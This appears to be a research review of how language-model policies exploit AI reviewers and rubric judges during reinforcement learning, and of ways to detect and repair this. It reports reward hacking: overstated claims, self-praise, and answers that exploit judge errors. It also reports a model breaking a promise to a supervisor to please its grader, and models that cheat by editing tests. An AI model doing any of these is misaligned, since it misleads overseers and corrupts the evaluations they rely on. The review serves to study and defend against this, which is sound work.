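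Comparing rewrites in the two directions is a better test than comparing a rewrite with the original. Papers with low first scores tended to rise after any rewrite and papers with high first scores tended to fall, partly because an extreme score usually includes some luck. That luck affects both rewrites equally, so subtracting one score from the other cancels it.

| Feature of the writing | Change in score when stronger | Change in score when weaker | Difference |
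|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on favourable comparisons in the results | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Assertiveness about claims and novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.54 |
| Breadth of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Signposting of contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
| Formal technical language | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.11 |
| Sophisticated vocabulary and syntax | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

The top three features all concern the strength of the paper's claims about its own work. Fancier vocabulary made no difference to the score. For novelty and breadth, cautious wording lowered the score more than bold wording raised it, so a policy trained on these scores would quickly stop qualifying its claims. That would make its papers worse, because readers need to know where a result stops applying.

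Yang and colleagues saw a similar pattern. Their system kept 49% of the revisions that repositioned a paper against earlier work and 45% of those that expanded the discussion, but only 28% of those that polished sentences and 30% of those that reformatted tables. These figures are less conclusive than those from Ming Li and colleagues because each revision combined several kinds of change.

One of Yang and colleagues' papers shows how reframing can raise a score. It proposed a measure of how well a method simplifies complex data and tested the measure on two data sets. The AI reviewer scored it 3 out of 10 and objected that two data sets were too few. The rewrite described the same two data sets as complementary. The reviewer then repeated that description as a strength, objected more mildly to the narrow scope, and gave the paper a 6. The rewrite also restated a known mathematical bound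 as a formal proposition, and the reviewer gave credit for theory. That addition is hard to reconcile with the rule against changing equations and proofs, although it contained no new mathematics.

Rewriting won praise more easily than it removed criticism. The reviewer's praise grew stronger in 86% of Yang and colleagues' revision rounds, but its criticism grew harsher in 32%. A review agent can raise a paper's score while criticizing it more harshly, as happened in 16% of the rounds in which the score rose. Scores usually levelled off at about 5.0 to 5.5 for papers with concrete gaps in their experiments, such as testing on a single data set.

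Evidence from unedited papers also suggests that AI reviewers give modest claims lower scores. *LLM-REVal* (2025) paired papers about limitations with similar papers that proposed a method, and all three reviewer models scored the papers about limitations lower. The pairs differed in more than tone, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide.

The experiments also disagree about whether the reviewer's comments help. Ming Li and colleagues had models rewrite a paper twice, and papers that received an AI review between rewrites scored no higher than those that didn't. But in Yang and colleagues' experiment, a system built around the reviewer's comments gained the most. The most likely explanation is that Yang and colleagues discarded revisions the reviewer rated lower, while Ming Li and colleagues kept whatever the model wrote. The lack of selection would also explain why ten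 rounds of editing achieved so little in *Review Arcade*, although the papers and models differed too. Reinforcement learning selects on the score at every step, so Yang and colleagues' larger gains are probably the better guide to what training would do.

### Using a stricter or a different reviewer

Telling AI reviewers to be stricter lowered their scores but did not make them less sensitive to wording on average. Ming Li and colleagues tried instructions that demanded concrete evidence for high ratings and told the reviewer not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. The average score of the rewritten papers fell from 6.30 to 4.93, but the average difference between the stronger and weaker versions grew from 0.46 to 0.72 for emphasis on results and from 0.47 to 0.61 for novelty. Because the five reviewers responded differently, Ming Li and colleagues conclude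 only that strictness had no consistent effect.

A reviewer that lowers every score by the same amount does not change how GRPO trains a policy, because GRPO uses only the differences in score between attempts in the same group.

Changing the reviewer model helps somewhat more. Yang and colleagues used their system to tune papers to one of three models, then had the other two review them. The mean gain was 1.42 points with the original reviewer and 0.88 with the others, so about 60% of the gain carried over. Results varied widely. Papers tuned to GPT-5-mini gained only 0.13 points with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while papers tuned to Sonnet 4.5 gained more with the older Sonnet 4 (1.93) than with Sonnet 4.5 itself (1.20).

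The gains also held under different reviewing guidelines. Papers tuned to ICLR's form gained 1.20 points on its scale of 1 to 10, or 13% of the range. Under the NeurIPS and ICML guidelines, whose scales run from 1 to 6, the same papers gained 0.60 and 0.53 points, or 12% and 11% of the range.

Lin Li and colleagues likewise found that reworded abstracts succeeded less often with a different reviewer or different instructions. They report that successful rewrites still gained about as much, but this means little because a paper counted as a success only if its gain was large enough to pass the significance test.

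Not all the reviewers in Ming Li and colleagues' experiment responded to rewriting in the same way. Claude Sonnet 5 lowered its scores by about 0.2 points on average after a rewrite, whether the new version was bolder or more cautious. Like the other four reviewers, it still tended to score the bolder version above the more cautious one.

If a policy learns to overstate its results, a reference panel will probably still inflate its papers' scores, but by less than the training judge does. A developer who treated the panel's scores as the papers' true quality would then mistakenly conclude that the research had improved.

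### Does clearer writing deserve a higher score?

The main objection to all these experiments is that the rewritten papers may be better. Reviewers are supposed to value clarity, and a reader who understands a method more easily may rightly judge it sound. In a blind comparison by Zhao and colleagues, people noticed improvements in AI-revised writing.

In Lin Li and colleagues' successful cases, the scores for soundness and contribution rose more than the score for presentation, which should have risen most if clarity were the reason. A new abstract can't make an experiment sounder, and the reviewer had the full paper both times. The new abstracts were also no more fluent than the originals, and those written from a summary were slightly less fluent, by a standard measure of how predictable a text is to a language model.

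The rhetoric experiment supports the same conclusion. Changes in the overall score correlated mostly with changes in the contribution and soundness scores, rather than presentation. With Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite as the reviewer under strict instructions and GPT-5.5 as the rewriting model, the correlations were 0.80 for contribution, 0.63 for soundness and 0.16 for presentation. The pattern was weak or absent for Claude Sonnet 5. Clarity also doesn't easily explain why stating the same result cautiously lost points, since a cautious sentence can be as clear as a bold one.

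Having experts score both versions of each paper without knowing which is which would best answer the objection. None of the five groups reports such scores. Yang and colleagues' three readers judged only whether the content had changed, not how good the papers were. Hatzel and colleagues call a human review of the edited papers the best experiment but say it is virtually impossible to run.

Testing whether experts score the two versions differently looks feasible, but it would take many reviews. In Cortes and Lawrence's model, a single reviewer's score has a standard deviation of about 1.23 points around the shared assessment. If experts vary that much and a different one reads each version, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 1.74 points. Detecting a true difference of half a point with 80% probability would then take about (2.8 × 1.74 / 0.5)² ≈ 95 papers,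 or 190 reviews. King and Worthington's comparison already used 134 expert reviews.

The closest existing evidence compares human and AI scores across different papers, not across two versions of the same paper. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 99,000 articles from the Research Excellence Framework, the UK's national assessment of university research. In many fields, the linguistic complexity of the abstract was more strongly associated with ChatGPT's scores than with a proxy for expert scores based on the authors' departments. This suggests that wording influences AI reviewers more than it influences people. But a proxy based on departments is a poor measure of any one article's quality, so it would correlate weakly with almost any feature of an abstract. The result is also in tension with Ming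 Li and colleagues' finding that more complex language had no effect. Perhaps complex abstracts tend to describe the kind of research that ChatGPT rates highly.

Another way to test the objection is to damage the evidence and leave the wording alone. *PaperAnchor* (2026) did this to 60 papers posted after the reviewer models' training data ended, changing five numbers in the text of each so that they contradicted the rest of the paper. More than 90% of the reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, while about 10% of the reviews of the unaltered papers quoted the same values by coincidence. Yet the scores fell only slightly. Deleting the five numbers changed the scores no more than reviewing the same paper twice did.

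An AI reviewer may quote a wrong number in its summary without detecting the error. Whether or not the reviewer detected the error, the contradiction had little effect on the score, so training a policy on that score would do little to keep its numbers consistent.

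## How training exploits the reviewer's errors

The rewriting experiments show that AI reviewers give points for bolder wording, but they don't show which of a reviewer's many errors a policy would learn to exploit during training. A policy learns to exploit an error only if it writes something that triggers the error and the reviewer scores that attempt higher than the policy's other attempts. A reviewer might give full marks to every plan written in Latin, but this would not affect training if the policy never wrote in Latin.

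### Which errors a policy finds first

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, used this idea to predict which error a policy will exploit first. They call the quantity exposure:

exposure = *N* × *p* × *a*

A pattern's exposure is the expected number of responses per training step that are wrongly rewarded for containing it. It equals *N* × *p* × *a*, where *N* is the number of responses the policy writes per step, *p* is the share that contain the pattern, and *a* is how often the judge wrongly accepts it. Suppose a policy writes 256 plans per step, 2% of them promise to control for all confounders without saying how, and the judge accepts 60% of these promises. The exposure is 256 × 0.02 × 0.6, or about 3.1. A pattern that the judge always wrongly accepts, but that appears in only one plan in 10,000, has an exposure of about 0.03.

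They tested the idea on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, using a language model as the judge to compare the policy's answer with the correct one. Some such judges accept a lone opening brace, the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim that the answer is correct. The policy, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, produced such patterns only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so the researchers planted 14 of them by fine-tuning it on a mixture of the patterns and its own correct answers. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these shares across three starting policies.

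The main experiment had 36 training runs with seven judges. In 12 runs, the policy came to exploit at least one pattern, meaning that the share of wrong answers of that kind that the judge accepted rose by at least five percentage points and stayed up. In all 12, the first pattern the policy exploited was the one with the highest exposure. It was the pattern the judge accepted most often in only six of those runs, and the one the policy wrote most often in only two. The policy did not exploit any pattern with an exposure below 1.92 in these runs. The confounder promise has an exposure of 3.1, which is above that level, but the level may not apply to research plans. Doubling a pattern's exposure roughly halved the number of steps before the policy exploited it.

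Planted examples made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data, which makes this experiment somewhat artificial. Lyu and colleagues therefore ran six more tests with only two planted patterns, which made up 3% to 3.8% of the data. In each test, one pattern was more common and the judge accepted the other more often. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the model exploited first in all six tests.

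A judge's accuracy poorly predicted whether the policy would exploit it. One judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.979 on the policy's ordinary answers, but the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model that judge was trained from scored 0.933, and the policy exploited it in one run of three. The more accurate judge accepted a lone brace as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other. This flaw barely affected its accuracy score because ordinary answers almost never consist of a lone brace.

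All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the original policy had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. GRPO explains why, because it rewards an attempt relative to the others in its group. In groups of eight, if the judge accepts a share *q* of the attempts, each accepted attempt has an advantage of

*Â* = √( 7(1 − *q*) / 8*q* )

The factor 7/8 comes from how the software estimates the standard deviation. Early in training, the exploitable judges accepted about 20% of attempts at hard problems, which gives an accepted attempt an advantage of about 1.9. They accepted 61–67% of attempts at easy problems, which gives an advantage of 0.7 to 0.8. An accepted trick therefore counted about 2.6 times as much on hard problems as on easy ones. On hard problems, it was often the only attempt in its group to earn a reward.

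A demanding rubric may create similar conditions. Goel and colleagues' smaller policy met only 12% of the rubric items before training, so if the reviewer wrongly credited a plan with a single item, that plan could have scored well above the rest of its group.

Exposure predicts only the first exploit. Once one pattern fills most of a group, the advantage goes to any other pattern that the judge accepts more often. In three of the four runs that paired a common pattern with one the judge accepted more often, the second pattern later replaced the first, even though its initial exposure was below 1.92. Blocking a known pattern helped only briefly. In two repeated runs, the researchers automatically rejected the pattern that the policy had exploited first, and the policy exploited a different one only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original run.

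These results come from one small policy and may not carry over to papers. A response counted as an exploit only if the pattern replaced the mathematics, whereas a paper can contain real research and one sentence that gets undeserved credit. Nobody has a complete list of such sentences, so a developer can't calculate the exposure of all of them. But the calculation is useful for known weaknesses. For example, a developer can count how often the untrained policy exaggerates its contribution, have experts check how often the judge gives credit for the exaggeration, and multiply the two rates.

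### How long quality keeps rising

Exposure can be used to predict which error comes first, but not how much real improvement precedes it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on preference labels from the large one, then optimised a policy against a small one. The large model's score, which they called the gold score, first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising.

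If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point, the gold score followed

*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*) for best-of-*n* sampling

*R* = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*) for reinforcement learning

The constant *α* describes the early gain, and *β* describes how strongly over-optimisation counteracts it. For best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more training data moved the peak to a larger *d*. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

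Random error can't easily explain the fall in the gold score. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, as in the earlier best-of-100 example, a higher proxy score always means higher average quality, even though it overstates the gain. The fall therefore suggests another kind of error, such as one that grows as the policy's outputs become more unusual.

More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved an upper limit on the average gain in true quality:

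gain ≤ *σ* √( 2 min{ *K*, log(1 + 2*pM*) } )

Further optimisation can't be relied on to improve true quality once *K*, the KL divergence that the developer allows, exceeds about log(*pM*), where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and *p* is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If *p* is near 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million roughly doubles this limit on *K* but raises the possible gain by only about 40%. Experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons fitted the predicted curve closely.

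The theorem assumes that someone chooses in advance which pairs to compare, without knowing which responses will matter, so it doesn't cover people who check what the policy is currently writing. Both papers study reward models trained on comparisons, so their formulas may not hold for a language model that grades research with a rubric.

### Wrong credit under a weak and a strong judge

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of rubrics. In it, researchers at the data company Scale AI trained a model with 7 billion parameters to answer open-ended questions in medicine and science. Each question had its own weighted rubric, which supplied the reward.

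They compared two training judges. The weak one, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a reference panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones before training. The strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both fields. The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which come from three different companies. CycleResearcher's second judge, in contrast, shared a base model with its first. Every 25 training steps, the panel graded the policy's answers to 300 test questions per field.

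With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's scores levelled off. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and had slipped to 0.36 by step 450. To find out what the policy was learning at each point, the researchers looked only at criteria that the training judge had not credited at the previous checkpoint but credited now. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

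exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects) / (weight of all new credits)

If the judge newly credits criteria worth 20 points and the panel unanimously rejects 13 of those points, the rate is 65%.

| Field | Training judge | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | Weak | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | Strong | stayed between 15% and 21% |
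| Science | Strong | stayed between 19% and 28% |

An ordinary accuracy test would have made the weak judge look much safer. Before training, it gave wrong credit on only 10% of all medical criteria and 20% of scientific ones. The rates among new credits were several times higher because they exclude criteria on which nothing had changed. Larger policies, with 14 or 32 billion parameters, earned higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates in medicine also rose by about 25 points.

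Mahmoud and colleagues also had a language model explain each of the 53,447 wrong credits, and grouped the explanations into three kinds of error:

- *Partial satisfaction* (36.0%). The criterion asks for several things and the judge accepts some of them. In a research plan, this could mean giving the point for "a control group and a sample size calculation" when the plan has only the control group.
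- *Implicit content* (34.6%). The judge credits something the text never states. A plan that recruits patients at two hospitals might get credit for checking whether the results differ between sites.
- *Imprecise matching* (29.4%). The judge accepts something related to what the criterion requires. A promise of "rigorous statistical testing" might count as a correction for multiple comparisons.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was almost the same for both and barely changed during training. The policy learned to write answers that triggered the same careless readings more often, rather than finding more unusual tricks.

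The panel also makes errors. Measured against about 3,200 medical and 3,200 scientific verdicts by human experts, its members scored between 79 and 81 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement. The strong training judge scored 80 in both fields, within the panel members' range, and the weak one scored 76 and 75. Requiring all three panel members to reject a credit makes the exploitation rate a conservative estimate, but some of the 15–28% under the strong judge could still be panel errors. Such errors are less likely to explain the large rise under the weak judge.

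Results on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics that was not used in training, support this. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to that score.

### When the judge is right but the rubric is incomplete

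Despite those results, a second comparison in the same study showed a problem that a stronger judge did not solve. The researchers compared answers from the final medical model trained with the strong judge with the untrained model's answers. When the panel of three models judged the answers using the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. When the same panel judged overall quality without the rubrics, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%.

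| Rating without a rubric, from 1 to 7 | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's answers contained more of what the rubrics listed and were worse in nearly every other way. About 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% was on criteria that require the judge to check that statements are true or that something undesirable is absent. During training, the share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of truth and absence criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

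Suppose a rubric has nine criteria for content and a tenth that says "contains no incorrect statements", each worth one point. If the judge applies every criterion correctly, a short answer that covers five of the nine topics without an error scores 6 out of 10, and a long one that covers eight topics and makes four false statements scores 8. The first false statement loses the tenth point, and the other three don't change the score. So once an answer contains one error, adding more material can raise the policy's score but not lower it.

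This is hard to fix by adding criteria, because it is far easier to list what a good answer should contain than all the ways an answer could mislead, ramble or exaggerate. Rubrics for research plans have the same bias when they list only what a good plan should include. A policy could meet more of these criteria by adding experiments until the plan was too expensive to carry out. Something like this may have begun in Goel and colleagues' run, where feasibility fell, but the word limit and the judge's guidelines may have kept the problem small.

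The evidence for this explanation is correlational. Among answers to the same question over the course of training, those that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20), but the proportion of their claims that were false was no higher (−0.01). The policy seems to have made more errors mainly because it made more claims, not because each claim was more likely to be false.

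This also affects how to read the 78.4%. The models judging without a rubric were instructed to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Judges with those instructions will tend to prefer the untrained model's shorter answers. No people compared the answers, so the size of the decline in quality is uncertain. The decline was much smaller on HealthBench questions, where overall quality fell from 4.64 to 4.41. The trained model's answers to those questions were 1.7 times as long as the untrained model's, compared with 2.8 times on the original questions.

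Still, the two kinds of judgement came from the same models and gave opposite results. Stronger training judges reduced the decline in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Even in the best case, science with the strong judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons judged without a rubric.

### Detecting reward hacking during a run

A developer who has only the training reward will not see any of this, because the reward keeps rising. In the two runs with the weak judge, it was highest at or near the last checkpoint, well after the panel's score had peaked. A reference panel can show when the two scores diverge, but it requires three of the best available models to grade hundreds of answers at every checkpoint.

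Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that needs no other judge, the self-internalisation gap. At each checkpoint, they show the policy the rubric and have it write answers. They then calculate how probable the policy finds those answers with the rubric in view and without it:

gap = average of [ log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it ]

If the averages are −0.8 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, the gap is −0.3. A gap closer to zero means the policy, seeing only the question, has become more likely to write what it would write if it also saw the rubric. The method assumes that answers written with the rubric are good. The panel rated these answers far above the policy's normal ones throughout the runs with the weak judge.

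The gap correlated closely with the panel's scores (0.91 to 0.97 within each run) and always peaked within 100 steps of them. With the weak judge, the gap stopped improving midway through training, at about the point where a developer should have stopped training.

However, the gap can't show that a rubric is incomplete, because it measures how well the policy has learned that rubric. With the strong judge, the gap kept improving to the end of the run, yet the panel without a rubric rated the resulting medical model below the untrained one. The exploitation rate can't show this problem either. A developer can find it only by having someone judge whole answers without the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each configuration only once, so it is unclear how much these signals vary between training runs.

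Testing such warning signs properly requires knowing when hacking began, which is rarely possible with a real judge because its errors are unknown and mixed together. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL in which they plant the error themselves. One judge grades each answer with a rubric, and a second checks whether the answer has a certain feature. The policy's reward is

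reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

The policy receives only the total, while the researchers also see the two parts. They used four features: particular words, phrases of blessing, praise of the answer itself, and a rigid format. They tested each feature in medical conversations and in instruction-following tasks, for a total of eight runs of a 4-billion-parameter model. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six runs. In the other two, the feature was probably too rare for the policy to find it in time, which fits the idea of exposure.

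They defined the start of hacking as the first step when the gap between the two rewards and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature were both above set thresholds. This ranged from step 68 to step 478. They compared these starting points with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, which is above 1 if the feature was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones.

| Task | Planted feature | Odds ratio | Onset of hacking |
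|---|---|---|---|
| Medical conversations | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | step 68 |
| Medical conversations | Particular words | 0.91 | step 91 |
| Medical conversations | Self-praise | 0.57 | step 460 |
| Instruction following | Particular words | 1.09 | step 116 |
| Instruction following | Rigid format | 0.86 | step 301 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | step 478 |

In both tasks, the policy took longer to exploit features that were rarer in successful answers. A plausible explanation is that when training reinforces good work, it also makes the features that often accompany that work more common, though six runs are too few to establish a rule. This would be a problem for scientific writing. Researchers have good reason to emphasise strong results, so emphasis is probably more common in the better ordinary papers, and a policy could pick it up early.

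Most of the features spread quickly once they began to appear, but the rigid format spread more slowly. The policy produced that format only 66% of the time even when the researchers explicitly asked for it, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A trick that is difficult to carry out spreads more slowly, even if the judge rewards it as much.

The policies that learned to hack the reward also did worse at their tasks. On HealthBench, training without a planted error raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. The two other medical runs in which hacking occurred ended at 43.2 and 44.4, slightly above the untrained model, so hacking prevented most of the improvement seen without a planted error.

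The onset dates mark when the feature became common rather than when quality began to fall, because the two rewards differ only by the bonus, so the gap between them is half the share of answers with the feature. The rubric score in CHERRL also comes from a language model, which may make its own errors.

Wang and colleagues used the dates to test an automated detector, an agent that reads the training logs. It has access to the tasks, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, forms a hypothesis about what has changed, measures it, then narrows down the step at which the change began. The best version's estimate of the onset was off by 20 steps on average, and most of that error came from the run with the rigid format. Two simpler monitors that examined each step in isolation detected nothing in three of the six runs. Self-praise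 in a single answer can look harmless, and the problem becomes visible only when the later answers all contain it. All six runs contained hacking, so this test does not show how often the detector would raise a false alarm.

Policies also learn to praise their own answers when nobody has planted a bonus for it. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a policy that increasingly claimed its answers met the rubric, even when the derivation or explanation the task required was missing. The researchers searched for such claims and had a judge regrade the 3,082 answers they found, with instructions not to give credit for the claims alone. The average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Stricter grading in general could explain part of the drop, but its size suggests that many of these answers had received much of their score for claiming to meet the rubric.

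### Policies that learn what graders want

In all the examples so far, a policy could exploit its judge without any concept of being judged. A model might also learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and then doing it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). It differs from reward hacking because a reward-seeking model behaves well if it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

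Reward-seeking is difficult to observe because a model that tries to please the grader and one that tries to do what its developers intend will act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and training manuals, which stated that the grader rewards one thing and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents that stated the reverse. The model is reward-seeking to the extent that the two copies then behave differently, each doing what it believes the grader rewards.

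They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, even though it needs the tool to finish its task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
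|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken the promise at close to this 87% rate before anyone changed its beliefs, so the documents did not teach it to lie. It stopped lying when it believed that honesty would be rewarded. In some of its written reasoning, it noted that leadership wanted honesty, considered what the grader would accept, and chose to satisfy the grader. A second test, on falsifying reports, gave a similar pattern.

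The late version also followed the grader more than the early one did on harmless coding-style questions, such as which quotation marks to use. Its choices between users' preferences and leadership's changed much less, so the shift was mainly in how much it followed the grader.

Training a model to reward hack seems to strengthen this tendency. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports results for two models that another organisation, Redwood Research, had trained to cheat by editing the tests that checked their code. The average difference between the two copies on a question of coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned cheating, so the models had apparently learned something broader than how to edit tests.

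If a policy trained against an AI reviewer became reward-seeking, measuring exposure before training would give too little warning. Exposure is how often the policy already produces a pattern, and most tricks are very rare at first. But a policy that reasons about its reviewer could use a rare trick deliberately because it expects the trick to score well. It might also adapt quickly to a new reviewer if it could guess what that reviewer rewards.

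For now, applying this to research writing is speculation. Højmark and colleagues mostly used short programming tasks, and their evidence that the tendency grows during training comes from a single run of one model. They suggest that developers could treat a sudden rise in the tendency as a sign that a grader is rewarding something unintended, but they haven't yet tested this. The method also takes a lot of computation to use during training, since their main experiment needed 36 fine-tuned copies of the model for each saved version.

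## Repairing the reward without people

Mahmoud and colleagues' runs showed that a stronger training judge reduces wrong credit but can't make up for an incomplete rubric. Developers have tried many other repairs that need no human checking. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards and found that researchers had tested most repairs against only one kind of error.

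### Panels of judges

A panel of models can outvote one judge's mistake, but only if the judges make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven companies on 1,000 questions about how two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. By the earlier formula for correlated errors, the nine judges were equivalent to 1 / (0.391 + 0.609/9) = 2.18 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise this above about 2.6.

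The panel of nine judges got 72.0% of the questions right. Its best member got 71.8%, and nine judges with independent errors would have got about 94%. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. A panel is still useful when nobody knows which judge is best, since the nine judges averaged about 67.5% on the first set. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges. Using judges from different companies hardly helped, because errors correlated at 0.39 between companies and 0.44 within them.

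These were short classification questions, and no policy trained on the votes. But the eight AI reviewers described earlier were only about as useful as three people, so panels that review papers probably have the same problem. A panel removes errors peculiar to one judge, but a policy can still exploit any mistake that most of the judges share. Using a panel also multiplies the compute needed for each verdict.

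### Withholding reward where judges disagree

A developer can also use a panel to decide when not to give a reward. Kohli's nine judges all agreed on 319 of the 1,000 questions. The panel was right on 90.9% of those and 63.1% of the rest. Training only on the unanimous verdicts would cut the error rate from 28% to 9% but discard two thirds of the data. The remaining errors are those all nine judges share, and a policy can exploit those most reliably.

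When judges disagree on a rubric criterion, the safest way to withhold the reward is to drop that criterion for every attempt in the group. Giving zero only to the attempts they disagreed on would teach the policy to avoid anything unfamiliar, including good ideas.

The nearest trials come from mathematics and suggest caution. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that was right about only 25–39% of the answers it accepted. Using its verdicts to weight a vote among the policy's answers improved training in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but using them to discard answers made training worse. In another study, on arithmetic tasks with a planted exploit, a fully reliable reward on every tenth step only reduced the damage. Preventing collapse required a reliable reward on every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the exploit.

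### Crediting only what the text contains

AI judges sometimes give credit for content that is missing altogether. Fan and Yoon (2026) measured this in *MetaRubric* using 1,000 medical answers that a training judge had marked as meeting a criterion. They had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met the criterion but keep the generic statements around it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted the generic statements instead, the two judges gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. Some deletions may have been incomplete, but credit from GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, depended little on the required content.

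Fan and Yoon's repair has the judge give three scores for each criterion, and the lowest one becomes the credit:

credit = min(satisfaction, coverage, support)

Coverage is whether the answer contains the required information, and support is whether the available evidence backs it up. Suppose a plan promises "rigorous statistical testing" and the judge gives it 0.9 for correcting for multiple comparisons. If the plan names no correction, its coverage and credit for that item should both be 0.

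The same judge gives all three scores, so all three could give credit for content the answer lacks. Fan and Yoon therefore add a second reward from a small model that reads only the answer and takes a multiple-choice test on the facts the answer should contain. Their full method, which also revises the rubric during training, scored 6.0 to 20.4 points higher than training with an ordinary judge on a test of biomedical research questions. On HealthBench's hardest questions, the gain was about 3 points.

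### Changing the rubric during training

None of this helps if the rubric lacks a criterion that matters. *RubricArmor* is one attempt to fix rubrics before training, but some faults appear only once the policy starts to exploit them.

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) kept adding criteria during training. At each step, a language model compared the current policy's answers with those of an earlier version and looked for differences that the rubric didn't cover. It turned these into about eight new weighted criteria per question. On science and mathematics problems, training on fixed rubrics written by people raised the score from 33.6 to 39.2, and adding the new criteria raised it to 41.5. Adding the same general criteria to every question instead raised it to only 39.7. The test rubrics contained only human-written criteria,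 so the criteria added during training were not used to measure the improvement.

The results on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers to everyday requests, are less encouraging because most of the apparent improvement came from longer answers. The fixed rubrics raised the win rate from 30.0% to 46.4%, and the growing ones raised it to 55.0%. After a correction for length, the starting win rate was 28.2%, compared with 28.0% for the fixed rubrics and 30.4% for the growing ones.

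Rezaei and colleagues also prove that the error in each training update is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding a criterion lowers this limit only if people want what it rewards. A mistaken criterion adds a new error, and here a language model decides which criteria to add.

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to a model that searches the web and writes long answers with citations. The model that writes the rubric is given several of the policy's attempts, with the documents found in each, and writes criteria for good features and for faults, such as copying passages word for word to make citations look accurate. Without the new criteria, average performance was up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened during training. The method requires a call to a large model for every group of attempts.

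The software keeps the rubric short by deleting any criterion on which all the attempts score the same and keeping those whose scores vary most. It can therefore catch a fault while only some attempts have it, but it drops the criterion once every attempt does. Comparing the policy with an earlier version, as Rezaei and colleagues do, could still reveal such a fault.

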